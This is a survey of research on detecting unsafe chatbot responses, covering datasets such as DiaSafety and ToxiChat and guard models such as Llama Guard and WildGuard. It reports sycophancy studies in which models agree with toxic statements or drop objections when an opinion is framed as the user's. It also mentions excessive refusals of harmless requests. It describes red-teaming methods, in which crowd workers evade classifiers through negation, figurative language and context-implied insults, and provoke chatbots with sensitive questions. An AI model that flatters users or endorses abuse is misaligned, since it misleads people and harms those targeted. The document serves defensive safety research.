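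For training data, Zhang and colleagues took 6,000 conversations from three million between pairs of Twitter users from 2015 to 2017. They chose a third by searching for suspicious phrases, a third at random, and a third because an early classifier was unsure about them. Crowd workers labelled about 10,300 of the 31,400 utterances as malevolent, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.80. BERT reached a macro-F1 of 80.4% at separating malevolent utterances from others, or 81.9% when it was also given up to three previous utterances. People scored 92.7% when the researchers compared one worker's labels with another's.

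Dinan and colleagues raise the strong objection that this data comes from Twitter rather than from conversations between people and machines. Zhang and colleagues define a malevolent response as one that comes from a system, but none of the original utterances did. One of their examples is "Get away from me", which a stranger on Twitter may have a good reason to write but an assistant usually doesn't. Machines also make mistakes that people make less often, such as setting an alarm when somebody asks about alcohol. The collection can teach a classifier to recognise rude replies, but it shows little about how often systems produce them or what else they get wrong.

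### DiaSafety: responses that are harmless alone

Context raised BERT's score by only 1.5 points in that test, perhaps because most malevolent tweets are rude by themselves. Sun and colleagues built a dataset, DiaSafety, and tried to remove every response that was rude by itself. It contains about 11,500 message-response pairs, and 45% of the responses are unsafe.

Most of the pairs come from Reddit, so the objection about Twitter applies here too, though less strongly. Sun and colleagues added material from existing collections, along with replies that DialoGPT and BlenderBot generated to messages likely to provoke unsafe ones. They discarded responses that the toxicity detector Detoxify scored above 0.3. Crowd workers then read each remaining response by itself, to confirm that it was harmless, and again with the preceding message.

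For three of the five categories, three workers judged each pair and the majority decided the label. They often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.50 for offending the user, 0.36 for biased opinions and 0.24 for ignoring a risk to the user's health. For the other two categories, unqualified medical advice and agreement with toxic statements, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to assign the labels. People checked a sample of 200 and confirmed 92 to 93% of the labels. A sixth category, opinions on sensitive topics such as politicians, proved too subjective to collect.

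The researchers first tried existing detectors on the test portion of DiaSafety. The recall figures below are for unsafe responses.

| Detector | Text it read | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 50% | 51% |
| Detoxify | response | 5% | 40% |
| Detoxify | message and response | 59% | 59% |
| Perspective | response | 6% | 41% |
| Perspective | message and response | 62% | 58% |
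| Build it Break it Fix it | message and response | 56% | 59% |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | message and response | 58% | 67% |
| RoBERTa trained on DiaSafety | message and response | 86% | 86% |

Detoxify and Perspective missed nearly all the unsafe responses when they read only the response. Detoxify was bound to miss them, because the researchers had already used it to remove the responses it could catch. Both detectors scored better when they also read the user's message, but probably because they were often reacting to toxic words in it. Neither can relate one turn to another, so they would react the same way if the system had objected to those words. Two other detectors were built for dialogue and can read earlier turns. Sun and colleagues suspect that these detectors had learned to ignore earlier turns, because so many of the unsafe responses in their training data were obviously unsafe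 on their own.

To measure directly how much context helps, the researchers trained RoBERTa with and without the preceding message. This time the model also had to identify the category.

| Category | What the system does | F1, response only | F1, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | insults the user indirectly or through sarcasm | 63.0% | 85.2% |
| Ignoring risk | overlooks or worsens a danger to the user's health | 59.2% | 77.2% |
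| Unqualified expertise | gives medical advice | 90.9% | 94.5% |
| Agreeing with toxicity | endorses a toxic statement | 80.9% | 94.5% |
| Biased opinion | expresses prejudice about a group | 48.6% | 66.0% |
| Safe | none of the above | 81.2% | 86.8% |
| Average | | 70.6% | 84.0% |

The average gain of 13.4 points is far larger than the gain on Twitter, but DiaSafety includes only unsafe responses that look harmless alone. Context would help an ordinary response classifier less, because many unsafe responses in a realistic mixture would be recognisable without it.

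Context barely improved the detection of medical advice, presumably because words about drugs and treatment are enough to identify it. Agreement scored 80.9% without context, which is surprising because a response like "I agree" should be impossible to judge alone. But the researchers had found these examples by searching for replies that express agreement, so within this collection, agreement was itself a clue that a response was unsafe. The two highest scores are also for the two categories that classifiers had labelled, so RoBERTa may partly have been learning to copy another classifier, which is easier than matching human judgement.

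Sun and colleagues then used their classifiers to compare three chatbots, BlenderBot, Plato-2 and DialoGPT. BlenderBot was the safest overall but the most likely to agree with toxic statements. In that category, the middle-sized BlenderBot gave unsafe agreement in 45% of its replies, compared with 9 to 15% for Plato-2. Plato-2 was the most likely of the three to say openly toxic things. The researchers suggest that BlenderBot agreed so readily because its developers had trained it to show empathy. Larger models weren't safer either, and the largest DialoGPT gave unsafe replies more often than the smallest one.

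### ToxiChat: how often people and models agree with offence

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied agreement more directly in *Just Say No*. Their collection, ToxiChat (not to be confused with *ToxicChat*, the collection of prompts to Vicuna), consists of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They chose half of the threads at random and half because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, then each wrote a reply to every thread.

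Five crowd workers read each thread. They marked whether each comment was offensive and whether its stance towards every earlier comment was agreement, disagreement or neutral. A comment counted as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five said so. Offence and stance are separate labels because a reply can support an insult politely or oppose it rudely. The workers found stance hard to judge, and their agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.22 overall and 0.18 for the models' replies. One reason may be that about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies didn't make sense in the conversation.

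The Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they replied to and 13% of the harmless ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one. Deng and colleagues later cited this work when reporting that language models were three times as likely to agree with toxic inputs, but the threefold difference was for the Reddit users, not the models.

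Baheti and colleagues think that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so those who reply tend to approve. A chatbot has to reply to everything, and if it is trained mostly on approving replies, it will learn that approval is the normal reaction to an offensive comment, even though most readers may have said nothing.

Still, agreement was less common than direct insults, which made up most of the models' offensive replies. Workers marked 389 of GPT-3's 2,000 replies as offensive and 179 of DialoGPT's. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, and only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's. The filtering apparently led DialoGPT to insult people without swearing, which makes the insults harder to detect with a word list.

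#### Detecting agreement

The best classifier that Baheti and colleagues trained on ToxiChat had an F1 for offensive content of 71% on human comments, 67% on GPT-3's replies and 49% on DialoGPT's. This suggests that a classifier that does well on human comments can do worse on a machine's replies, as the objection to the Twitter data implies. However, DialoGPT's replies were also less often offensive, which alone tends to lower F1.

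Stance was much harder to classify. The classifier with the best overall stance score had an F1 of only 35% for agreement, while RoBERTa scored 94.5% for agreement with toxic statements in DiaSafety. The tasks differ, since a ToxiChat classifier had to consider every pair of comments in a thread, and only about one pair in ten showed agreement. But real conversations are more like ToxiChat than DiaSafety, where nearly half of the examples in this category are unsafe. The 94.5% is therefore probably a very optimistic estimate of how well such a classifier would work in use.

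#### Training a model not to agree

Baheti and colleagues also tried to change how DialoGPT replied. They labelled Reddit threads automatically and used about 250,000 of them for each experiment. They trained one version of DialoGPT only on safe and neutral replies. They trained another on mixed replies, each tagged with its type, and then supplied the "safe" and "neutral" tags when generating replies. Two people judged the replies that each version and BlenderBot gave to 250 offensive threads.

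| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unchanged | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, safe and neutral replies only | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, with tags | 21.6% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 22.8% |
| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% |

Baheti and colleagues report that their best result was a 19% reduction in agreement and a 29% reduction in offensive replies. The number of agreeing replies fell from 53 to 43 out of 250, a difference that could be due to chance. The tags didn't reduce agreement. Training on safe replies without regard to stance increased agreement from 14% to 18%, by an automatic measure.

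BlenderBot again gave the fewest offensive replies but agreed most often, frequently opening with "I know right?" A developer who tested only for offensive wording would have picked it as the safest of the four. The training also did little to make DialoGPT object to offensive comments, because Baheti and colleagues had found too few clear examples of disagreement on Reddit and left them out. DialoGPT mainly learned to avoid taking a position.

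### Do current assistants still agree with abuse?

Those chatbots are now obsolete, and developers have since trained assistants much more heavily in how to respond to users. Recent work suggests that open agreement has become less common, though the evidence is indirect.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, tested three 2024 models for it with 353 opinions about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism. In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 3% of the opinions, Gemini 1.5 Flash with 11% and GPT-4o mini with 18%. These rates are markedly lower than those in earlier tests of older models. In Arabic, the same models agreed with 21%, 36% and 45%. Whatever reduced agreement in English seems to have worked less well in other languages.

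The prompts attributed the opinion to "one of my friends", so they don't show whether a model would agree with the user's own opinion. They also offered "neutral" as a possible answer, which may have made neutral replies more common. Many of the opinions were ordinary political views, so agreeing with them wasn't necessarily unsafe.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of siding with the user in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to comment on 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, presenting each post first as somebody else's and then as the user's own. When a post was presented as the user's, models that had disagreed with it sometimes found some merit in the opinion or avoided taking a position, but they rarely or never switched to agreeing. Llama 3.3 moved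 from disagreement to partial agreement on 47% of the posts it had opposed, Claude on 18% and GPT-4o on 13%. GPT-5 took no position on 18% of the posts it had opposed.

Some models objected even less when told that the user was upset, though Claude hardly changed. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the user had recently been angry, the share of its objections that it dropped, taking no position instead, rose by 63 percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain because GPT-4o had opposed only about 38 posts, but telling it that the user was distressed had a similar effect.

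Models also tended to hold back criticism of what users had done. On 200 posts about personal conflicts, they left out between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama) of the criticism they had made when the same person was a third party. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) cites a similar finding that chatbots endorsed users' views more often than human peers did.

The instructions Li and colleagues gave the models may account for part of the effect they found. They asked the models to evaluate the third party, but sent the user's post without asking for a judgement, so a model could reasonably have replied without giving one. That would explain some of the neutral replies, but not the shift from disagreement to partial agreement.

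The evidence from conversation logs is less reassuring. *EMBRACE* (Aldayel and Alokaili, 2025) compared assistants' replies to toxic opinions with those of human experts. The experts mostly disagreed, especially when the toxicity was explicit, whereas the assistants were more likely to agree with explicit toxicity and to stay neutral when it was subtle. But some of the logs are the Vicuna conversations from 2023. The study also counts requests for offensive stories or jokes as subtle toxic opinions, so some of the "agreement" may be a system doing what the user asked.

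Assistants can be built to respond differently. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) studied chatbots designed to talk to people who had posted toxic comments. About a fifth of the conversations included trolling or hostility, and the chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging the person to reflect. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* covers newer general assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but it studies abuse of the assistant itself, so it offers little evidence of whether assistants agree with abuse of other people. None of these studies measures how often the newest assistants agree with hateful statements about a group.

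If assistants have mostly replaced agreement with neutrality, whether that solves the problem depends on whether a neutral reply counts as safe. Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT to be neutral and counted that as an improvement. Aldayel and Alokaili expect a system to oppose toxic opinions, so they count neutrality as a failure. Between these positions is DiaSafety's annotation guide, under which a reply is biased if it plays down a racist statement as a fact or a joke. If exchange D had ended with "People see these things differently", Baheti and colleagues would have called the response safe, Aldayel and Alokaili would not, and DiaSafety's annotators would have had to decide whether it played down the insult.

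## Collecting examples to train the classifiers

Twitter and Reddit supply plenty of rude replies, but few of the people who wrote them were trying to get past a classifier, and hardly any were talking to a chatbot. To fill these gaps, researchers at Facebook asked crowd workers in 2019 to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss. In 2020 they asked crowd workers to provoke chatbots, and collected labels for the chatbots' replies. The two detectors from this work could read earlier turns but still did poorly on DiaSafety, partly because of how the researchers gathered their examples.

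### Wikipedia comments as the starting point

Both projects began with comments from the public discussion pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered 63 million of these comments, written between 2004 and 2015, and hired crowd workers to label about 116,000 of them. The workers decided whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They could also mark whether an attack was aimed at the recipient ("you suck"), at a third party ("Bob sucks") or was being quoted, but the researchers didn't use those details.

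In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks according to most of their annotators, too few to train a classifier well. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which brought the share in the whole collection to 11.7%.

About ten people labelled each comment, and they often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45). Wulczyn and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the share of annotators who saw an attack did better than one trained only on the majority's verdict, even at predicting that verdict. Their classifiers processed each comment without the discussion around it.

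The same project released *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, in which annotators judged over 100,000 comments as toxic or healthy. A public competition in 2018 used another version, usually called Wikipedia Toxic Comments, with six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) merged the six into a single "offensive" label, which covered about a tenth of the comments. A BERT model trained on this collection identified offensive comments in the test portion with an F1 of 83%.

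### Writing messages that a classifier misses

An F1 of 83% on Wikipedia comments is weak evidence that a classifier can catch people who are trying to avoid detection. Dinan and colleagues used a game to find out how easily people could evade it. A crowd worker wrote a message, and the classifier immediately marked it as safe or offensive. The worker scored a point for an offensive message that the classifier marked as safe. Each worker played for five points, with two attempts at each, and the points had no cash value. Half the time the game also suggested a subject, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to vary the messages.

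The researchers told workers to write something that wasn't "ok to send in a friendly conversation" with a new online acquaintance, instead of defining offensive language by a list of categories. This let workers use their own sense of what is rude, but workers also judged whether their own messages were offensive and had a reason to say they were. The researchers report that the examples were clearly offensive.

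The researchers collected 1,000 messages that had got past the Wikipedia classifier, then trained a new classifier on those messages together with the Wikipedia data. In the second round, workers had to write messages that both classifiers missed. The researchers added another 1,000 messages to the training data and repeated the process for a third round.

Workers' average score in the game fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, because the new classifiers were harder to get past. Having to beat the old classifier as well added little difficulty, since less than 1% of the time did it catch something that the new one missed.

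For comparison, the researchers also asked workers for 3,000 offensive messages without any classifier to beat. They called these messages "standard" and the others "adversarial". About 18% of the standard messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1 to 3% of the adversarial ones. To get past the classifier, workers used negation, figurative language ("snakes hiding in the grass") and remarks that are offensive only if the reader knows, for example, that many cultures object to eating cats.

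All these messages were offensive, so the researchers needed safe ones too. They took them from conversations in which pairs of strangers got to know each other, and two workers checked each message. They used nine safe messages for every offensive one. The table gives the F1 for offensive messages after the third round.

| Training data | Wikipedia test | Standard test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
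| Wikipedia only | 83.3% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Wikipedia and standard messages | 82.1% | 88.0% | 41.8% |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 78.0% | 83.7% | 67.6% |

The Wikipedia classifier scored zero because the adversarial test contains only offensive messages that it had already missed. The other two scores in that column are a fairer comparison, since workers had not written the messages to beat either of those classifiers. Training on adversarial messages raised recall on this test from 29% to 65% but lowered precision from 77% to 70%. It also made the classifier more likely to flag ordinary text as offensive. On Wikipedia comments, its precision was 71%, compared with 85% for the classifier trained only on Wikipedia.

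The nine-to-one ratio makes these scores better than they would be in use. Dinan and colleagues chose it to match the Wikipedia data, where offensive comments were probably common only because of the extra comments from blocked users. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, fewer than 1 in 100 were attacks. The final classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe messages in the adversarial test. If 10 of 1,000 messages were offensive, it would raise about 30 false alarms, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong even if it caught all 10.

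### Adding the conversation

In a fourth round, workers saw part of a conversation between two strangers and had to write an offensive reply that would get past the best classifier from the earlier rounds, which read only the reply. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, because workers could now use the conversation to imply an insult without stating it. In one example, a speaker mentions working at a gas station, and the other tells the speaker that they need to follow their dream of not working in one. The replies averaged 37 characters, compared with 46 for the third-round messages.

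The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies and trained several classifiers on them, with and without the preceding conversation. Adding the conversation raised BERT's F1 from 59.0% to 66.4% when the input marked which words belonged to the reply, but only from 56.8% to 60.5% without that marking. It lowered the F1 of fastText, a simpler method that averages the numbers representing each word, from 37.1% to 23.6%. Averaging mixes the reply with everything before it, so the extra words make the reply harder to judge.

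Context helped more here than in *ConvAbuse* or *ToxicChat*, where it made almost no difference. This is probably because the workers had to find replies that a classifier without context would miss, while people who insult a chatbot out of annoyance have no reason to be so subtle.

Each offensive line in this fourth collection is a reply written by one person to another. A classifier could learn from the collection how people hide insults, but it contained no examples of what goes wrong when a machine replies.

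### Provoking a chatbot

In 2020, Xu and colleagues, a group at Facebook that included Dinan, also had crowd workers try to defeat a machine, this time by making a chatbot say something offensive. The published version, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), explains that they did this because most recent research on detecting and preventing offensive language had "focused exclusively on human-generated data".

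Each conversation had 14 turns. The worker spoke first and tried to chat naturally while getting the chatbot to say something unsafe. After each reply, the worker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, fewer than 10%, fewer than half, or at least half. At least three other workers later labelled the messages from both sides as safe, hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or otherwise offensive. They agreed moderately on whether a message was offensive (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53).

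The collection has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and the chatbots produced roughly a third of those. Based on the counts for each chatbot, about a quarter of the chatbots' replies were offensive, compared with just over half of the workers' messages.

The rate depended heavily on the chatbot. It was 29% for BlenderBot, 10% for BlenderBot with a filter, 47% for DialoGPT and 90% for a model the researchers had set to a "hostile" style. Xu and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because workers got better at provoking chatbots as the collection went on. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 13% of safe ones, so abuse worked better, but innocent-looking questions also worked.

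The instructions to workers also affected the data. Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers could already catch. When the researchers suggested open questions about sensitive subjects instead, workers wrote fewer offensive messages and drew more unsafe replies. The odds that the worker in the conversation would call a reply unsafe about doubled, but the odds that other workers would do so rose by only about a fifth. The new instructions may partly have made workers quicker to see offence in a reply they had been trying to provoke.

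### What the chatbot conversations added

Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers with and without the chatbot conversations. The 2019 classifier in the table is the version that reads earlier turns. All figures are F1 scores for offensive messages.

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Standard messages | Adversarial messages | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 classifier | 81.2% | 89.0% | 51.4% | 48.3% |
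| New, without chatbot conversations | 85.0% | 90.7% | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| New, with chatbot conversations, latest message only | 83.3% | 93.5% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| New, with chatbot conversations and earlier turns | 83.3% | 93.6% | 83.9% | 80.8% |

Training on chatbot conversations raised F1 on that kind of text by about 20 points and made little difference on other text. A larger classifier trained without those conversations scored no better on them (60.7%), so the gain came from the data. Because letting the classifier read earlier turns added only 2.5 points, the researchers conclude that the adversarial nature of the data mattered most. But familiarity could also explain much of the gain, since even the classifier that read only the latest message had learned from the same chatbots and the same pool of workers as the test. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed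 to train a classifier on ordinary conversations with the same chatbots.

A classifier also needs about as much context in use as it had in training. One trained on single messages scored 77% on single messages but 67% when it also received three earlier turns. One trained with three earlier turns scored 81% with them and 68% without them. Moving a classifier to a part of the system that supplies a different amount of context can therefore lower its score by more than ten points.

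### The filter in use

The researchers then used these classifiers in the two-sided filter described at the start, with a change of subject as the substitute reply. They tested it on 180 conversations in which workers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Some people judged whether the next response was acceptable. Others compared pairs of ordinary conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

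| System | Acceptable responses to provocation | Preferred over unfiltered BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, no filter | 55.0% | | |
| With the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| With the new classifier, no chatbot data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With the classifier trained on chatbot data | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |

None of the preferences differs significantly from an even split, so people found the filtered chatbots about as engaging as the original. This matters because a system that changed the subject at every turn would also score well for safety. The last column is the best sign that the final filter didn't do this. The final filter was the safest of the three on provocative conversations and interrupted ordinary ones least.

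A second classifier, which flagged sensitive topics such as religion and medical advice, raised the share of acceptable responses further, to 96.6%. Used alone, it made the chatbot less engaging, and people preferred the unfiltered version in 63% of comparisons. The researchers also tried using a classifier to rewrite the chatbot's training data instead of filtering its output. This gave 75.6% acceptable responses, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a filter.

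The test somewhat favours the newest filter. A third of the 180 conversations came from workers who had been provoking chatbots that used older filters, and so had been looking for what those filters missed. Nobody had yet been able to do the same with the new filter. It still had obvious failures, such as when the chatbot was asked whether it had a least favourite country and replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there. The filter passed both the question and the answer.

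### Can one classifier serve both sides?

Xu and colleagues' filter uses one classifier for both user messages and system responses, but their results don't show whether that is a good idea. The F1 of 80.8% covers a mixture of the two, so the classifier could be much better at judging one than the other. The 94.4% doesn't separate them either, because the system changes the subject if the classifier flags either side. In conversations where users are often provocative, a filter could produce most of that improvement by recognising offensive user messages, even if it never judged a response correctly.

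The training data for this shared classifier came from people and machines in quite different situations, and annotators answered different questions about it.

| Text | Who wrote it | How it got its label |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Editors, to one another | Crowd workers judged whether it was toxic or an attack |
| Adversarial messages (2019) | Workers trying to get past a classifier | The writer judged that it was not "ok" to send to a new acquaintance |
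| User messages (2020) | Workers trying to provoke a chatbot | At least half of three or more outside workers called it unsafe |
| System responses (2020) | Ten chatbots | The worker who provoked it thought at least half of people would object, or at least half of all the raters called it unsafe |

The last two rows come from the same conversations but follow different labelling rules. If the worker who provoked a chatbot's response thinks most people would object to it, the response counts as unsafe even when three outside workers call it safe. The same sentence from a user would count as safe if those three workers called it safe. Xu and colleagues gave extra weight to the provoking worker because that person had paid closer attention to the conversation. The reason is sensible, but as a result the classifier learned a somewhat stricter standard for chatbots than for people.

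Sun and colleagues offer evidence for using separate classifiers. A detector trained first on toxic comments and then on DiaSafety reached a macro-F1 of 80% on DiaSafety, while their own classifier, which had no earlier training on toxic comments, reached 86%. They conclude that training a classifier to judge single messages makes it worse at judging replies in context. They recommend using one classifier to check whether a response is offensive by itself, and then a second to check whether it is unsafe as a reply.

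The comparison is imperfect because Sun and colleagues' system combined five classifiers, one for each category of unsafe response, while the other was a single model. It also supports separating offence that is visible in the wording from offence that depends on context. This split differs from the one between users and systems, because both kinds of offence can occur on either side of a conversation. For example, a person wrote the reply about the gas station, which is an insult that depends on context.

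There is also evidence that sharing helps. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, trained one language model to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether a response is a refusal. They report that this gave better results than training a separate model for each task. Llama Guard, from Inan and colleagues, is also a single model for both prompts and responses. In both cases, however, each prompt and its response had separate labels, which often differ. In Inan and colleagues' data, 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses were unsafe, so at least 678 unsafe responses must have followed a safe prompt.

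This evidence supports using one model for both what users say and what systems say, but with separate labels. Much of what a classifier has to learn, such as which words are slurs, is the same for both. What counts as a mistake differs, and the model can learn that difference only if its training examples record it.

#### Responses go out of date

Users' insults also change more slowly than systems' responses. Wikipedia comments from 2004 to 2015 still helped to detect abuse of chatbots in *ConvAbuse*, whereas a system's responses can change as soon as a developer replaces or retrains the model. In the 2020 collection, the share of offensive replies ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the chatbot, and the kind of mistake varied too. The earlier ToxiChat results are consistent with this, since the classifier that Baheti and colleagues trained did much worse on DialoGPT's replies than on human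 comments.

Researchers nevertheless kept using old classifiers to judge new models. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) used the 2020 classifier, rather than Perspective, as its main measure of whether responses were safe, partly because Perspective doesn't consider context. That was reasonable, but every response in the classifier's chatbot data came from a system built in 2020 or earlier. Those examples hardly cover the mistake a newer model makes when it avoids insults but gives clear instructions for something dangerous.

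### Models as writers and judges

Generating responses with a current model is one way to keep the examples up to date. Inan and colleagues took people's opening prompts from an earlier collection by the AI company Anthropic and replaced the original replies with new ones generated by one of Meta's own Llama models. Some of the new replies were cooperative and others were refusals. In-house experts then labelled both the prompt and the response in each of the 13,997 pairs.

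By 2024, language models were doing much of the writing and labelling. They wrote most of the prompts in the *WILDGUARD* training data, as well as the responses. The researchers told several models either to comply with a prompt or to refuse it, to get matching examples of each. GPT-4 then labelled the results. When people checked 500 items, their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. People also disagreed with each other. In the separate test set, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators) was 0.55 on prompts and 0.50 on responses.

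This method can produce far more examples than hiring people to provoke a chatbot, and it can cover requests that few people would send. But a model told to refuse may not refuse the way it would without that instruction, and a classifier trained on a judge's labels can learn the judge's mistakes. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) adds a check by a second model. DeepSeek-R1 writes a category label and an explanation for each example, and GPT-4o-mini discards examples where the two are inconsistent. A wrong label with a persuasive explanation can still pass this check if both models make the same mistake.

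Generated data also becomes outdated. *GLiGuard*, from May 2026, still uses the 2024 *WILDGUARD* training data, adding GPT-4.1 labels for harm categories and jailbreak methods. Its example responses therefore come from models such as GPT-3.5, Vicuna and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which are now several generations old.

When a language model labels the data, its mistakes do the most damage in the test set, because a classifier that repeats them is scored as correct. Rao and colleagues avoided this by having three people label each pair in their test set and removing pairs on which no two agreed. Mishra and colleagues used a single language model to label all 41,944 prompt-response pairs, including the test portion, and had people label only a small sample.

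## Guard models that judge both prompts and responses

Classifiers such as Perspective learn one standard from labelled examples and apply it to every text. A guard model such as Llama Guard takes as input a set of rules, the conversation and an instruction specifying whose message to check. One model can therefore check both user messages and system responses, and a developer can change the rules without retraining it, though it may not follow the new ones well.

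### What a guard model reads

Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard's input with four parts: a policy, an instruction, the conversation and a format for the answer. The table shows two such inputs for exchange C, in which the system objects to the user's insult. Both use a made-up policy with a single rule.

| | Checking the prompt | Checking the response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | O1, insults: do not insult a group of people or agree with somebody who does. Objecting to an insult is fine. | The same |
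| Instruction | Check the user's message. | Check the system's message. |
| Conversation | The user's message: "People in the next town are all stupid." | That message, and the system's response: "Calling a whole town stupid isn't fair." |
| Answer format | "safe" or "unsafe", then the codes of any broken rules | The same |
| Correct answer | unsafe, O1 | safe |

Llama Guard's own policy might allow the user's message. Its hate category covers slurs and hostility based on characteristics such as race, religion or national origin, and living in the next town isn't obviously one of those.

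The guard generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer can use the probability the guard assigns to "unsafe" as a score to compare with a threshold.

A model could learn to ignore the policy and just remember what unsafe text looks like. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues altered the policies in their training examples. In some examples they removed categories that the text didn't violate, and in others they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

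A policy can also contain rules that make sense only for prompts or only for responses. Under Llama Guard's policy, if a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, any response without links to health resources is inappropriate, even a supportive one.

### Llama Guard and WildGuard

Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard from the smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to keep running costs low. They trained it on three-quarters of their labelled pairs and tested it on the rest, where its AUPRC was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. OpenAI's moderation classifier scored 0.764 and 0.769, and Perspective scored 0.728 and 0.699.

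Llama Guard had a large advantage in its own test, because the experts who labelled the test data had also labelled its training data under the same policy. On the prompts in *ToxicChat*, it scored 0.626, ahead of OpenAI's 0.588 and Perspective's 0.532. Part of the drop must come from the lower base rate, since about half of the messages in Llama Guard's own test were unsafe and only about 7% of those in *ToxicChat* were toxic.

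Changing the policy text helped Llama Guard with unfamiliar labels. On prompts OpenAI had labelled, it scored 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when the input also included a few examples of each category. OpenAI's classifier, trained on similar data, scored 0.856.

Han, Rao and colleagues released WildGuard in 2024, adding a label for refusals to the two labels that Llama Guard produces. They also trained it to recognise harmful requests that users disguise with jailbreaks. They found it about as accurate as GPT-4 on all three labelling tasks.

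The refusal label is useful because a safe response isn't necessarily a refusal or a good answer. In exchange C, the system objects to an insult without refusing anything. If it had refused to answer the harmless question in exchange A, the response would have been safe but useless, and a developer who looked only at harm labels wouldn't have noticed. *GLiGuard* gives measuring such excessive refusals as one reason to detect refusals separately.

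Refusals can also mislead a guard during training, because response labels in the training data are closely tied to refusal wording (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *When Refusal Looks Safe*). Aegis 2.0, a 2025 collection of labelled prompts and responses, includes a wider range of safe behaviour. According to Feng and colleagues, its developers had a language model write 5,200 additional safe responses. Some refuse directly, while others explain why a request could cause harm, offer a different kind of help or change the subject.

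### Qwen3Guard and later guards

Llama Guard labels every message either safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from 2025, can also label a message "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines a controversial response as one that isn't explicitly harmful but could become risky or offensive in some contexts or to some audiences. Qwen3Guard's instructions for prompts and responses are nearly identical, except that for responses the guard must also determine whether the system refused. *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of Arabic language models, describes versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a variant that checks text as a model writes it.

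The third label leaves developers to decide what to do with controversial messages. A service for children might block messages that a service for adults might allow. The third label also complicates testing, because most tests have only two labels, so researchers have to count "controversial" as one or the other.

Other developers have tried to make guards better at following unfamiliar policies. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, built such a guard for Roblox, a gaming platform. In their example, talk about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children. They trained the guard on more than 384,000 examples and kept each source's categories instead of merging them into one list, so that it would learn to follow different policies. The training examples include instructions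 for judging both prompts and responses.

Having a guard reason before it answers also seems to help with new policies. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on WildGuard's data. One gave only a verdict, while the other first wrote an explanation, which it had learned to do from examples by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning raised F1 only from 83.4% to 84.6% on prompts and from 83.1% to 83.6% on responses. On two tests with unfamiliar policies, it raised the average from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with 68.8% for WildGuard itself. A model trained on one-sentence explanations did as well on the standard tests as one trained on long explanations, but scored only 85.4% on unfamiliar policies.

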